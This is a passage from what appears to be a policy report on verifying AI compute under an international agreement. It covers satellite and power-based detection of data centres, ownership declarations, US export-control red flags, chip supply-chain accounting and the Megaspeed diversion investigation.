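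Epoch's estimate of the same site's power from its cooling was less precise, at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. That range is too wide to test a chip count, though the Federation of American Scientists calls the result "in line" with the published figure.

The value of images is in some dispute. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts could hardly extract the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. Epoch's work since then suggests that they were too pessimistic about power. They were right about chip types, and the Federation of American Scientists agrees that images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. After the builders leave, an operator can replace every chip in a hall without changing anything visible from above. (The two bodies of work overlap: the author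 of the Federation's report contributed to Epoch's satellite analysis.)

Permits can fill in some of what images leave out. Most data centres have diesel generators, so their operators usually need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. It may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators often buy enough backup generators to carry the site's full load, so the generators' total capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable, because a growing number of the largest AI sites have backup for much less than their peak power. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and many local governments outside the United States don't publish them.

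A utility meter measures the electricity a site actually uses, but the utility has to cooperate, and a site that generates its own power may draw little from the grid. Many large operators now build gas turbines on site for ordinary commercial reasons, so inspectors would need to meter those too. Meter readings may eventually also give some indication of how a site is used. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could usually detect the regular rhythm of a large training run from a facility's total power in simulations, but this method does not count chips.

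Thermal images can show whether cooling equipment is giving off heat. In March 2026 a drone surveyed a data centre in Vineland, where a 50 MW building had all its rooftop cooling in place and a reported start date of October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concluded from the thermal images that the building was not operating. Anyone counting fans would have estimated its working capacity at 50 MW. This is one case, from a company that sells such monitoring, but it illustrates how thermal images can help identify the most common innocent reason for excess capacity, which is that equipment was installed before the chips. However, a thermal image captures only one moment, and a state can refuse to let drones or aircraft fly over the site.

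### How detection weakens with size

Undeclared sites are much harder to recognise among other buildings when they are small.

Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This is weak evidence that small sites are undetectable, because a method that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit on this analysis alone, but they acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already be able to find them.

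They have a better reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 MW, which is that the cooling equipment changes:

| H100-equivalents | Steady load | Typical cooling | Where else the equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
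| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract attention. The chillers for 1,000 H100-equivalents would look normal on a hospital. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its air conditioning looks ordinary.

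The loads in the table assume 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The H100 itself needs more, about 1.45 kW in the worked example, while Colossus 2 already uses only about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. As chips become more efficient, more computing capacity will fit below a 10 MW detection limit. The argument from cooling towers also has exceptions. Stargate Abilene, one of the largest sites in the world, uses air-cooled chillers. Its many chillers make it conspicuous, but a 10 MW site with the same equipment would be less so.

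Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than finding one on a map of a whole country. Epoch usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or another database, then looks for the building. When its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found the site by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Even with these leads, Epoch warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. For now, 100 MW is probably the more realistic detection limit for a search without leads.

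Automated searches could lower it, but the general-purpose tools are not yet good enough. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tests how well AI models recognise infrastructure in satellite data. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of real sites a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.51 on data centres, about what a model would score if it found half of them and half of its detections were wrong. No model scored above 0.20 on electrical substations. Only a simple final layer was trained on top of each existing model, so a system built specifically to find data centres would probably do better.

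Sites this small still matter if developers can split a training run among them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of groups of about 5,000 chips. A site with 5,000 H100s would use about 7 MW for its computing equipment, which is below Clymer's limit. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states should rely mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain and search for secret data centres as a supplement.

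Deliberate concealment worsens all these limits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not entirely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues expect satellite, aerial and infrared images to be most useful for finding hidden sites when inspectors can also visit suspicious locations.

### Other heavy users of electricity

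A method that finds every large data centre will also find many buildings that are not AI data centres. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to exclude, because they are also full of computers that run day and night and need cooling. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States, more than the number of AI data centres in Epoch's worldwide database. Their estimated combined capacity is 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW.

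Metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady loads of 10 MW or more, as do some large hospitals and university campuses. At 1 MW, the list also includes cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. Most other commercial buildings use much less electricity at night than during the day, so a flat load can narrow a search to buildings that run around the clock, but it can't show which of them house AI.

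Looking at cooling and power together removes some of these false positives. A paper mill, for example, has a flat load but no rows of chillers beside a windowless hall. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two signals as independent, which is nearly true for ordinary factories but not for cryptocurrency mines or data centres that store company records, where the same computers produce both the steady load and the heat. Most of the large sites of this kind found in a power search would also show up in a search for cooling equipment. Inspectors would need different evidence to separate them from AI data centres, such as the owner's business or records of its chip purchases.

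This problem hardly arises at declared sites, whose operators have already said that they hold accelerators.

### What Epoch has found so far

Epoch's database is the best available measure of what outsiders can learn without a right of entry. It opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, the figure given in the first section. By late 2026 it covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power. Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that these sites held 46% of the world's capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

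A small research group roughly tripled its coverage in 13 months, mostly from public sources and commercial images. A well-funded inspectorate could presumably find more. But even at the top of the interval, about a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity would be at sites that Epoch has not catalogued. Epoch's database also includes few sites that opened before 2024.

Most of the 96 sites are in the United States, where local governments publish many permits and substations are usually outdoors. In China, operators often put substations inside buildings. An inspectorate that used Epoch's methods would therefore have more precise estimates for American sites, and a discrepancy there would be stronger evidence than one of the same size in China. The inspectorate could allow a wider margin where it has fewer sources, but it would then miss more violations there. Or it could require every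 operator to declare peak power and cooling capacity along with the chip count, and to give inspectors access to meter readings. This would reduce the difference between countries and make the formulas more accurate everywhere.

Even at a well-documented site, it can be unclear who is using the chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the whole Nebraska site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, across four generations and variants of Google's TPU. Epoch was confident that Google owned the chips but only speculated that Google DeepMind was using them.

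## Ownership and customers

Google owns the chips at its Omaha site, but at many data centres there are several companies between the owner and the user. One company may own the building and another the chips. A cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet, may run the chips, and another company may buy capacity in bulk and resell it. The company that trains a model may have no contract with the owner of the building or of the chips. If an inspectorate asked only for "the owner" on its declaration form, it might learn only the landlord's name.

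### Whose law reaches the site

Ownership helps show who could order a violation or stop one, and which governments can demand records. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a state has authority over what happens on its territory and can also claim authority over its own companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

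A data centre in Chile with an American operator may answer to two governments. Inspectors could compare the host state's declaration with records from the operator's home state. A government planning a violation would probably prefer a domestic operator, which answers to no other government. The two governments' claims can also conflict, and a legal right to records doesn't guarantee that anyone will hand them over.

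To estimate how often foreign companies run data centres, Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for projects outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about "sovereign" computing projects and checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

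| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company (other countries) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

Investment value stands in for computing capacity, because few projects publish chip counts. By that measure, US companies operate 48% of the total and 56% of the projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because some countries, particularly China, publish little about their data centres, and because asking about "sovereign" projects may have turned up more government-backed sites than ordinary commercial ones.

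Public sources did not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, partly because many were still being planned. An indicator that flagged every site without a publicly known operator would therefore flag more than half of them, too many to help choose which to inspect. If the agreement required operators to declare themselves, a missing operator would be much rarer and much more informative. Foreign involvement is also too common to be suspicious, since 537 of the 775 projects involved a company or government from another country.

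### What the customer mix can indicate

A single dominant tenant is mostly evidence of how serious a violation at the site could be, because a customer that rents most of a large site is better placed to train a large model than 500 customers with a few chips each. But leading developers often get their computing this way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A dominant tenant would be more suspicious if it had no known AI business or shared directors with the site's owner.

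An operator that sells to resellers may not know who the final users are. When a large share of its capacity is resold, everything else it declares about its customers is less reliable, though this does not by itself suggest a violation.

Unexplained changes in a site's customers may be more useful than its customer mix at any one time, because comparing a site with its own past doesn't penalise it for its type of business. If a site served 300 small customers in March and a single large one in June, or if its main tenant left and its power use stayed the same, inspectors could ask a specific question. Such changes can have many innocent explanations. In Richardson and colleagues' data, 12% of projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers.

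Customers from particular countries matter only if a rule restricts their access, as US export controls do.

### The US list of red flags

The most developed public list of such indicators is in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses exports of AI chips. It gives chip sellers 11 red flags for recognising buyers who may divert chips to restricted destinations, meaning Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Two of the flags refer to October 2022 because the controls on advanced chips began then.

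| Type | What should concern a seller | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying history (2 flags) | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received far more afterwards | The company is new, or its AI business grew |
| Address and public presence (4 flags) | A home address for an order too large for personal use; a virtual or legal office; little presence online, or a website that differs between languages; an address shared with a party on a US blacklist | Start-ups use shared offices and may not advertise |
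| Ownership and location (2 flags) | The seller can't establish where the chips will go or where the parent company is based; the purchaser's address is in a country that requires a licence | Investors own the company through several layers; the sale has a licence |
| Role in the deal (1 flag) | The recipient is a freight forwarder, bank or other business with no use for many AI chips | Forwarders also handle lawful shipments |
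| Infrastructure (1 flag) | The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips | The grid connection is late |
| Customers (1 flag) | A cloud provider can't confirm that its users are headquartered outside China | It sells through resellers |

BIS based the list on diversion schemes it had identified, but it published no figures on how many honest buyers raise the same flags, and it gave the flags no weights. An inspectorate would need those figures and weights to turn the list into a risk score.

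The infrastructure flag is the easiest to check from outside because the formulas in the previous section apply directly. The example site in that section needs about 102 MW. If its substation could supply only 30 MW, some of the chips it ordered might be going to another building. Inspectors could apply this test before any chips arrive. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that it has the infrastructure, and recommends confirming the statement with a visit or an independent auditor.

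Too little power is a red flag, but BIS also advises sellers to scrutinise data centres that can run more than 10 MW of servers with advanced chips, because such sites could give companies from restricted countries enough accelerators to train AI models. This concern is about how serious a violation would be, since a 12 MW site is not obviously more likely to break the rules than an 8 MW one. The guidance is unclear on whether the 10 MW includes cooling. The threshold is about 6,900 H100s if it covers only IT power, or about 4,900 if it covers total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

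### Headquarters instead of location

A company can get around a location-based rule by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, US rules have therefore required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a restricted country, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company itself is elsewhere. When BIS stopped enforcing a broader set of chip rules in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, an exporter can now be liable even if it did not know who the buyer's parent was.

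Under this approach, an inspectorate would trace ownership past the company named on the lease to the ultimate parent. But a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips is not necessarily in violation, because it may have a licence or may have bought the chips before the rule existed. The 2026 guidance also lets "bona fide" operators keep using their existing chips until BIS gives further notice.

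US rules did not treat cloud customers similarly until November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules. A data centre outside China could generally serve Chinese customers lawfully, although from May 2025 BIS listed a failure to rule them out as a red flag.

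BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in restricted countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. One H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which need only 1.1 MW of IT power.

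An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule adds their capacity together. A change of customers after the chips arrive can also create a need for a licence, even if nothing changes at the site.

### How honest companies trigger the flags

Ownership and customers can show that someone had a motive or an opportunity to break the rules, but not what the chips computed. A company may also hide its parent for other reasons, such as avoiding publicity or tax. Megaspeed is under scrutiny in Washington over a reported $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, but *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports only that some of the chips may have gone to China.

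Nobody has published figures on how often legitimate new cloud companies trigger the BIS flags, but the definitions imply that nearly all trigger at least one. A company founded after October 2022 is flagged because it can't have bought advanced chips before that date. An older company avoids that flag but triggers the other one on buying history if it expanded much during the AI boom. A start-up that also has a virtual office, a grid connection due in six months and resellers who don't reveal their customers has four flags. All four come from being new and growing fast, so an inspectorate shouldn't count them as independent pieces of evidence.

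In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 sites are in violation. If 8 of the violators and 400 of the 990 compliant sites belong to companies with no purchases before October 2022, inspecting every site with that flag would give a hit rate of 2%, only twice the base rate. Refusing to name an ultimate parent is presumably rarer. If 3 violators and 10 compliant sites refused, inspecting those sites would give a hit rate of 23% but miss the other 7 violators. These numbers are invented, and an inspectorate could learn the real ones only by also inspecting sites without flags.

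### What operators could declare without naming customers

BIS suggests that sellers ask each customer for its line of business, where its parent company is headquartered, where the chips will be installed, and whether it will use, stock, resell or rent them out. An inspectorate could ask owners and operators for the same information. They would resist a request for a list of their customers more, because the list is commercially sensitive and inspectors may come from a competitor's country.

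Much of the useful information doesn't require names. Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. From these a provider could probably tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing it used, without seeing its code or data. An operator could declare:

- the ultimate parents of the building's owner, the chips' owner and the operator
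- the share of capacity that the largest customer uses, and the share that the operator sells to resellers
- the share of capacity by customers' home country, in broad bands
- the share whose final users the operator has not identified
- the chip-hours spent on training and on inference
- any large change in these figures since the last declaration

The operator's own AI teams should count as customers. Heim and colleagues want oversight to also cover internal use, so that an AI company can't avoid it by not calling itself a customer. If Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site, a form that covered only outside customers would omit DeepMind.

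Site totals would still not reveal a customer that spreads its work across many sites. A company renting 5,000 H100s at each of ten large sites has 50,000 in all, but might not look unusual at any of them. An independent registry could give each large customer a code that every operator must use, so that the inspectorate could add up the customer's capacity without learning its name. During a visit, inspectors could check a few codes against contracts, which would stay on site. A customer could still be identified from its home country and share of capacity if it is the only company in that country big enough to rent 20,000 accelerators.

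Operators could also declare how they check their customers. A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register lets companies export certain chips to China only if the recipient screens its remote users. But a dishonest operator can describe a thorough screening procedure it doesn't follow as easily as it can invent a plausible customer mix, so inspectors would need other records to compare with the declaration.

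### Using a US list under a multilateral agreement

BIS wants to know whether chips, or access to them, will reach people whom the United States wants to exclude. An AI agreement would more likely limit what every member may do with its accelerators. If China were a member, a Chinese headquarters could not reasonably be a red flag unless an American one was too. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that Beijing has already criticised the 2026 guidance on headquarters. Beijing would probably object more strongly to an international inspectorate using the same test.

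Five of the 11 flags could carry over almost unchanged: home addresses, virtual offices, a thin public presence, implausible recipients and missing power. The two on buying history would need a new date, such as the day the agreement took effect. The other four refer to particular countries or to US blacklists, but parts of them are still useful. For example, a refusal to name the parent company is a reason for concern wherever the parent is based.

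The closest neutral substitute for a restricted country would be a state outside the agreement, whose companies could rent capacity in a member state to do work that members have banned. Heim and colleagues warn of a related problem, that AI work will move to places with weaker oversight unless many countries adopt the same rules. States might still object to this indicator, but any of them could exempt its companies by joining the agreement.

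A larger problem is that the US list could overlook much of the world's computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues combine their 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of this capacity is in the United States, and roughly estimate that US law might reach 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The flags on headquarters would rarely count against the operators of that capacity. That makes sense for export controls, which are meant to keep chips from other countries. But if an agreement limited large training runs, well-known American companies with transparent ownership would be among those most able to break it, and inspectors using a score copied from BIS would tend to go elsewhere.

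## Gaps between declarations and supply-chain records

BIS wrote its red flags to catch buyers who might pass chips on to someone else. An inspectorate could also look for missing chips directly, by comparing an operator's declaration with records of the sales and shipments that brought accelerators to the data centre. Sellers, carriers and customs offices hold many of these records, rather than the operator. Inspectors can then ask about any discrepancy.

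### The accounting identity

If every record is complete, this should hold for any site:

chips received − chips transferred out − chips retired = chips declared

An inspectorate that has already counted the chips once can start from that count:

gap = last count + received − transferred out − retired − declared

Suppose inspectors counted 20,000 accelerators in January. During the year the site received 6,000 more, sent 1,500 to another site and scrapped 500, so it should now have 24,000. If the operator declares 21,000, the gap is 3,000.

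A positive gap means that supply-chain records show more chips than the operator declared. Unless one of the records is wrong, the site has undeclared chips or some chips left without a record. A negative gap means that the operator declared more chips than the inspectorate can trace to a seller. An operator with something to hide has little reason to over-declare, so a negative gap usually points to incomplete supply-chain records, although the untraced chips could also have been smuggled.

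A declaration that matches supply records does not prove that all the chips are at the declared site. An operator that received 24,000 chips could move 3,000 to a secret building and still declare 24,000. Only a count at the site would reveal the shortfall. Without supply records, the same operator could declare 21,000, show inspectors 21,000 and pass. Supply records are most useful for telling inspectors how many chips they should find.

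An inspectorate can draw up these accounts for a site, a company or a whole country. Company accounts are easier to compile than site accounts because customs papers usually name an importing company rather than a building. Moves between a company's own sites also cancel out. However, if a company with ten data centres has a gap of 3,000, inspectors can't tell from its account which of them to visit.

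### Records from the factory to the server hall

| Step | Main records | Where the trail weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The chipmaker's orders and output | Outsiders don't know how many chips on each silicon wafer work |
| Sale by the chip designer | Invoices and serial numbers | The buyer is often a server maker or distributor |
| Server assembly and resale | Server makers' orders and invoices | Intermediaries may resell the servers |
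| Customs | Exporter, importer, value, product code | The importer's address may be an office, and the code may cover other equipment |
| Installation | Delivery notes and the operator's inventory | The operator controls these records |

The biggest gap in supply-chain records comes after Nvidia sells its chips. Companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build them into servers, which they sell to data centres directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). Individual accelerators are much harder to trace once they are inside complete systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

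A sale can also be real while its stated purpose is false. In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced an indictment over servers allegedly diverted from the United States to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Epoch AI values the Nvidia chips at $2.5 billion and describes the alleged buyer as a pass-through company that redirected the servers. In a scheme like that, the seller's invoices would look normal, and someone would find the gap only by comparing them with the chips at the buyer's premises.

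Customs entries are often the only records that outsiders can get, and analysts have to guess at much of what was shipped. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduced an entry for a shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024. The exporter was Aivres Systems of San Jose, and the importer was Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. At Speedmatrix's registered address, reporters found a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. The entry lists a value of $25.4 million and modules of Nvidia's H800 chip, but not the total number of chips, so an analyst would have to estimate it from an assumed price. The shipment held about 1,000 chips if each cost $25,000, including its share of the server, or about 635 if each cost $40,000. The product code covers a broad category of computer equipment, so a search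 by code alone would also return many shipments without accelerators.

Governments can improve these records. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to another Fortune (2025) report. That July, Malaysia announced it would require permits for all exports and transfers of the chips. Permit records would supply the "transferred out" figure in the identity, which import records lack, but only for companies that apply for permits.

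### How many chips have a known owner

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to their owners. The other 4.5 million are probably harder to trace, because the largest technology companies buy in bulk and report their spending to investors, while smaller buyers often do neither. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, equal to only 3% of the untraced chips, so a worldwide count with this many chips untraced can't show whether a company of that size has lost any.

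Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that analyses trade records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which would buy roughly 400 chips at the average price implied by Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS says this is almost certainly an undercount, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Experts cited by the New York Times estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled into China. If they are even roughly right, open trade records can prove that a smuggling route exists but are very weak evidence of how many chips pass through it.

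### Why honest accounts don't balance

Delivery lag is probably the most common innocent cause of a gap. A seller records a chip when it ships, while an operator may not declare it until it is running. If a growing site receives 2,000 chips a month and takes three months to install them, its declaration will omit about 6,000 chips at any given time. Operators also store chips when the building or its grid connection is late. A declaration form could reduce these gaps by asking operators to list chips in storage and in transit as well as installed ones.

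Confusion over units can produce much larger gaps. Many servers hold eight GPUs on one board, so an operator that declares the number of boards instead of GPUs will appear to be missing seven eighths of its chips. In November 2026 Singapore charged an executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each held eight, that would be 7,336 chips. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each package contains two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia has sometimes counted each piece as a GPU. If a seller counted pieces and an operator counted packages, half the chips would appear to be missing.

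Other mismatches come from the way companies ship and repair equipment:

- A company may buy servers in one country and install them in another, so that the invoice and the import record point to different places.
- Operators send faulty chips back to the maker, and the replacement counts as a new delivery unless someone records the return.
- Customs officials in two countries may put the same server under different product codes.
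- Second-hand chips may arrive without any record from the original seller.

Many of these causes leave recognisable patterns. A gap caused by delivery lag should close within a few months if purchases slow down, and a units error produces an unusually exact ratio between the declared and recorded figures. A gap that keeps growing after deliveries have stopped deserves more attention.

### Mismatches in chemical and nuclear trade

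Chemical inspectors have long worked with declarations that don't match. When a state exports a chemical on the treaty's less restricted lists, both it and the importing state declare the amount. The OPCW records a discrepancy if the two figures differ by more than a set quantity (30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals), and it finds discrepancies in most of the larger transfers. These may arise because the two governments assign a shipment to different years, treat a mixture differently, or disagree on whether goods passing through a port count as imports.

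Yet OPCW inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance at industrial sites in 2024. Their inspections did not target these discrepancies, so the result doesn't prove that every mismatch had an innocent explanation. Still, when more than half of transfers fail to match, a mismatch is little reason to suspect anyone.

The IAEA's accounts for nuclear material have almost the same form as the identity for chips. Inspectors take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with a measured inventory. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero because operators have to measure plutonium in liquids and powders, and some of it sticks inside the equipment. A plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The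 agency also compares the exporting state's report of a shipment with the importing state's report of its receipt.

Accelerators should be easier to account for than either. They are whole objects with serial numbers, so two honest counts of the same hall should agree exactly, and inspectors could match individual chips instead of totals. At a site with 50,000 H100s, a 2% tolerance would allow 1,000 undeclared chips to go unnoticed, compared with 20,000 for a power estimate. But this precision depends on getting serial numbers from sellers and operators. If an AI inspectorate had to estimate chip counts from customs values and assumed prices, the precision of its accounts would be closer to that of the OPCW's.

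Gaps between declarations and supply-chain records are a better guide to violations once operators have had a chance to explain them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are in violation, and that all 10 have gaps, as do half of the 990 compliant sites. If inspectors visited all 505 sites with gaps, 2% of the visits would be to violators. Suppose instead that the inspectorate first asks for delivery notes and storage records. These explain 95% of the gaps at compliant sites, but two violators also give explanations that the inspectorate accepts. That leaves 25 compliant sites and 8 violators, so 24% of visits would be to violators. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a risk score should give little weight to a new discrepancy and much more to one that the operator has failed to explain.

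### Megaspeed's purchases and the first US visit

The Megaspeed case is the best public example of a large gap between the number of chips a company imported and the number visitors saw. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and the company says it complies with US export controls.

Speedmatrix dates from 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road split off its overseas business in Singapore. The New York Times counted more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia products to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it was based in California.

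The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). The statement doesn't describe the activity. The New York Times reported that a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia that September because of suspicions about how much the company was buying. Three people familiar with the visit said officials were concerned to find Nvidia equipment still in its boxes.

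Boxed chips worry inspectors because a company can show them to a visitor and then ship them elsewhere. But Megaspeed had received about $1 billion of equipment in roughly three months, so even an honest new company would have needed time to install it all. US officials suspected that some chips had been sent on to China, but a year later they had no conclusive evidence.

The purchases continued after the visit. *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* summarises a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Megaspeed made most of them in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. A US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start on that date, though the Trump administration scrapped it. A smuggler would have wanted to buy before then, as would any cloud company that expected permits to slow its deliveries.

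### The count that did not match the imports

Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs records found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells. Nvidia staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the company's data centres, according to inventory details that US officials received. If "a few thousand" was 5,000, at least 63,000 were somewhere else.

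The missing chips may have been in storage. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number of stored chips matched the number missing from the data centres. The number in storage would have shown whether any chips were still unaccounted for, and how many.

Nvidia's public statements became slightly more cautious over time. In October 2025 it told the New York Times that its staff had visited Megaspeed that week and found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November it said the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". In mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. If 1% of the 136,000 GPUs were unaccounted for, that would be 1,360 chips.

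Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary because they count different things. The New York Times' figure of nearly $2 billion covers one subsidiary over one year, while Bloomberg's $4.6 billion covers imports into two countries over almost three years. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites purchases of more than $4.8 billion over two years. On 1 December 2026 International Business Times (2026) relayed a Reuters report of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. Because that figure counts contracts rather than deliveries, an inspectorate that compared it with the chips on site might think most of the chips were missing when many had never been shipped.

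Sources also conflict on when deliveries ended. The Justice Department says Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and trade records seen by the New York Times indicated that advanced chips had stopped arriving by late July. But Bloomberg's summary mentions another batch of Blackwells in November. Nvidia's decision may not have stopped shipments of equipment that server makers had already bought, or the customs records may have been late or wrong. No official statement explains the November shipment.

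The "no sell" date helps explain why Megaspeed had placed no orders for months, which Nvidia confirmed in October 2025 without giving a reason. If the Justice Department's date is right, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed when it publicly defended the company.

### The June 2025 check and the criminal investigation

Singapore's police and customs service separately began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere.

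In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June, BIS agents checked the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US statement calls this an "enforcement action" conducted with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's account calls it a "voluntary" post-shipment verification and adds that its police interviewed Huang the same day as part of their own case. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may agree to a visit by foreign officials who have no power to enter without its consent.

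The two governments' accounts are harder to reconcile with earlier reporting. Singapore says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed through the June check. The New York Times' sources said US officials had shared their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia after the September 2024 visit. US officials might have raised the general problem without naming the company, but nobody has confirmed that. Singapore's statement is on the record, unlike those of the newspaper's anonymous sources, although Singapore has an interest in showing that it acted independently.

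The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June check. In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over the possible false declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

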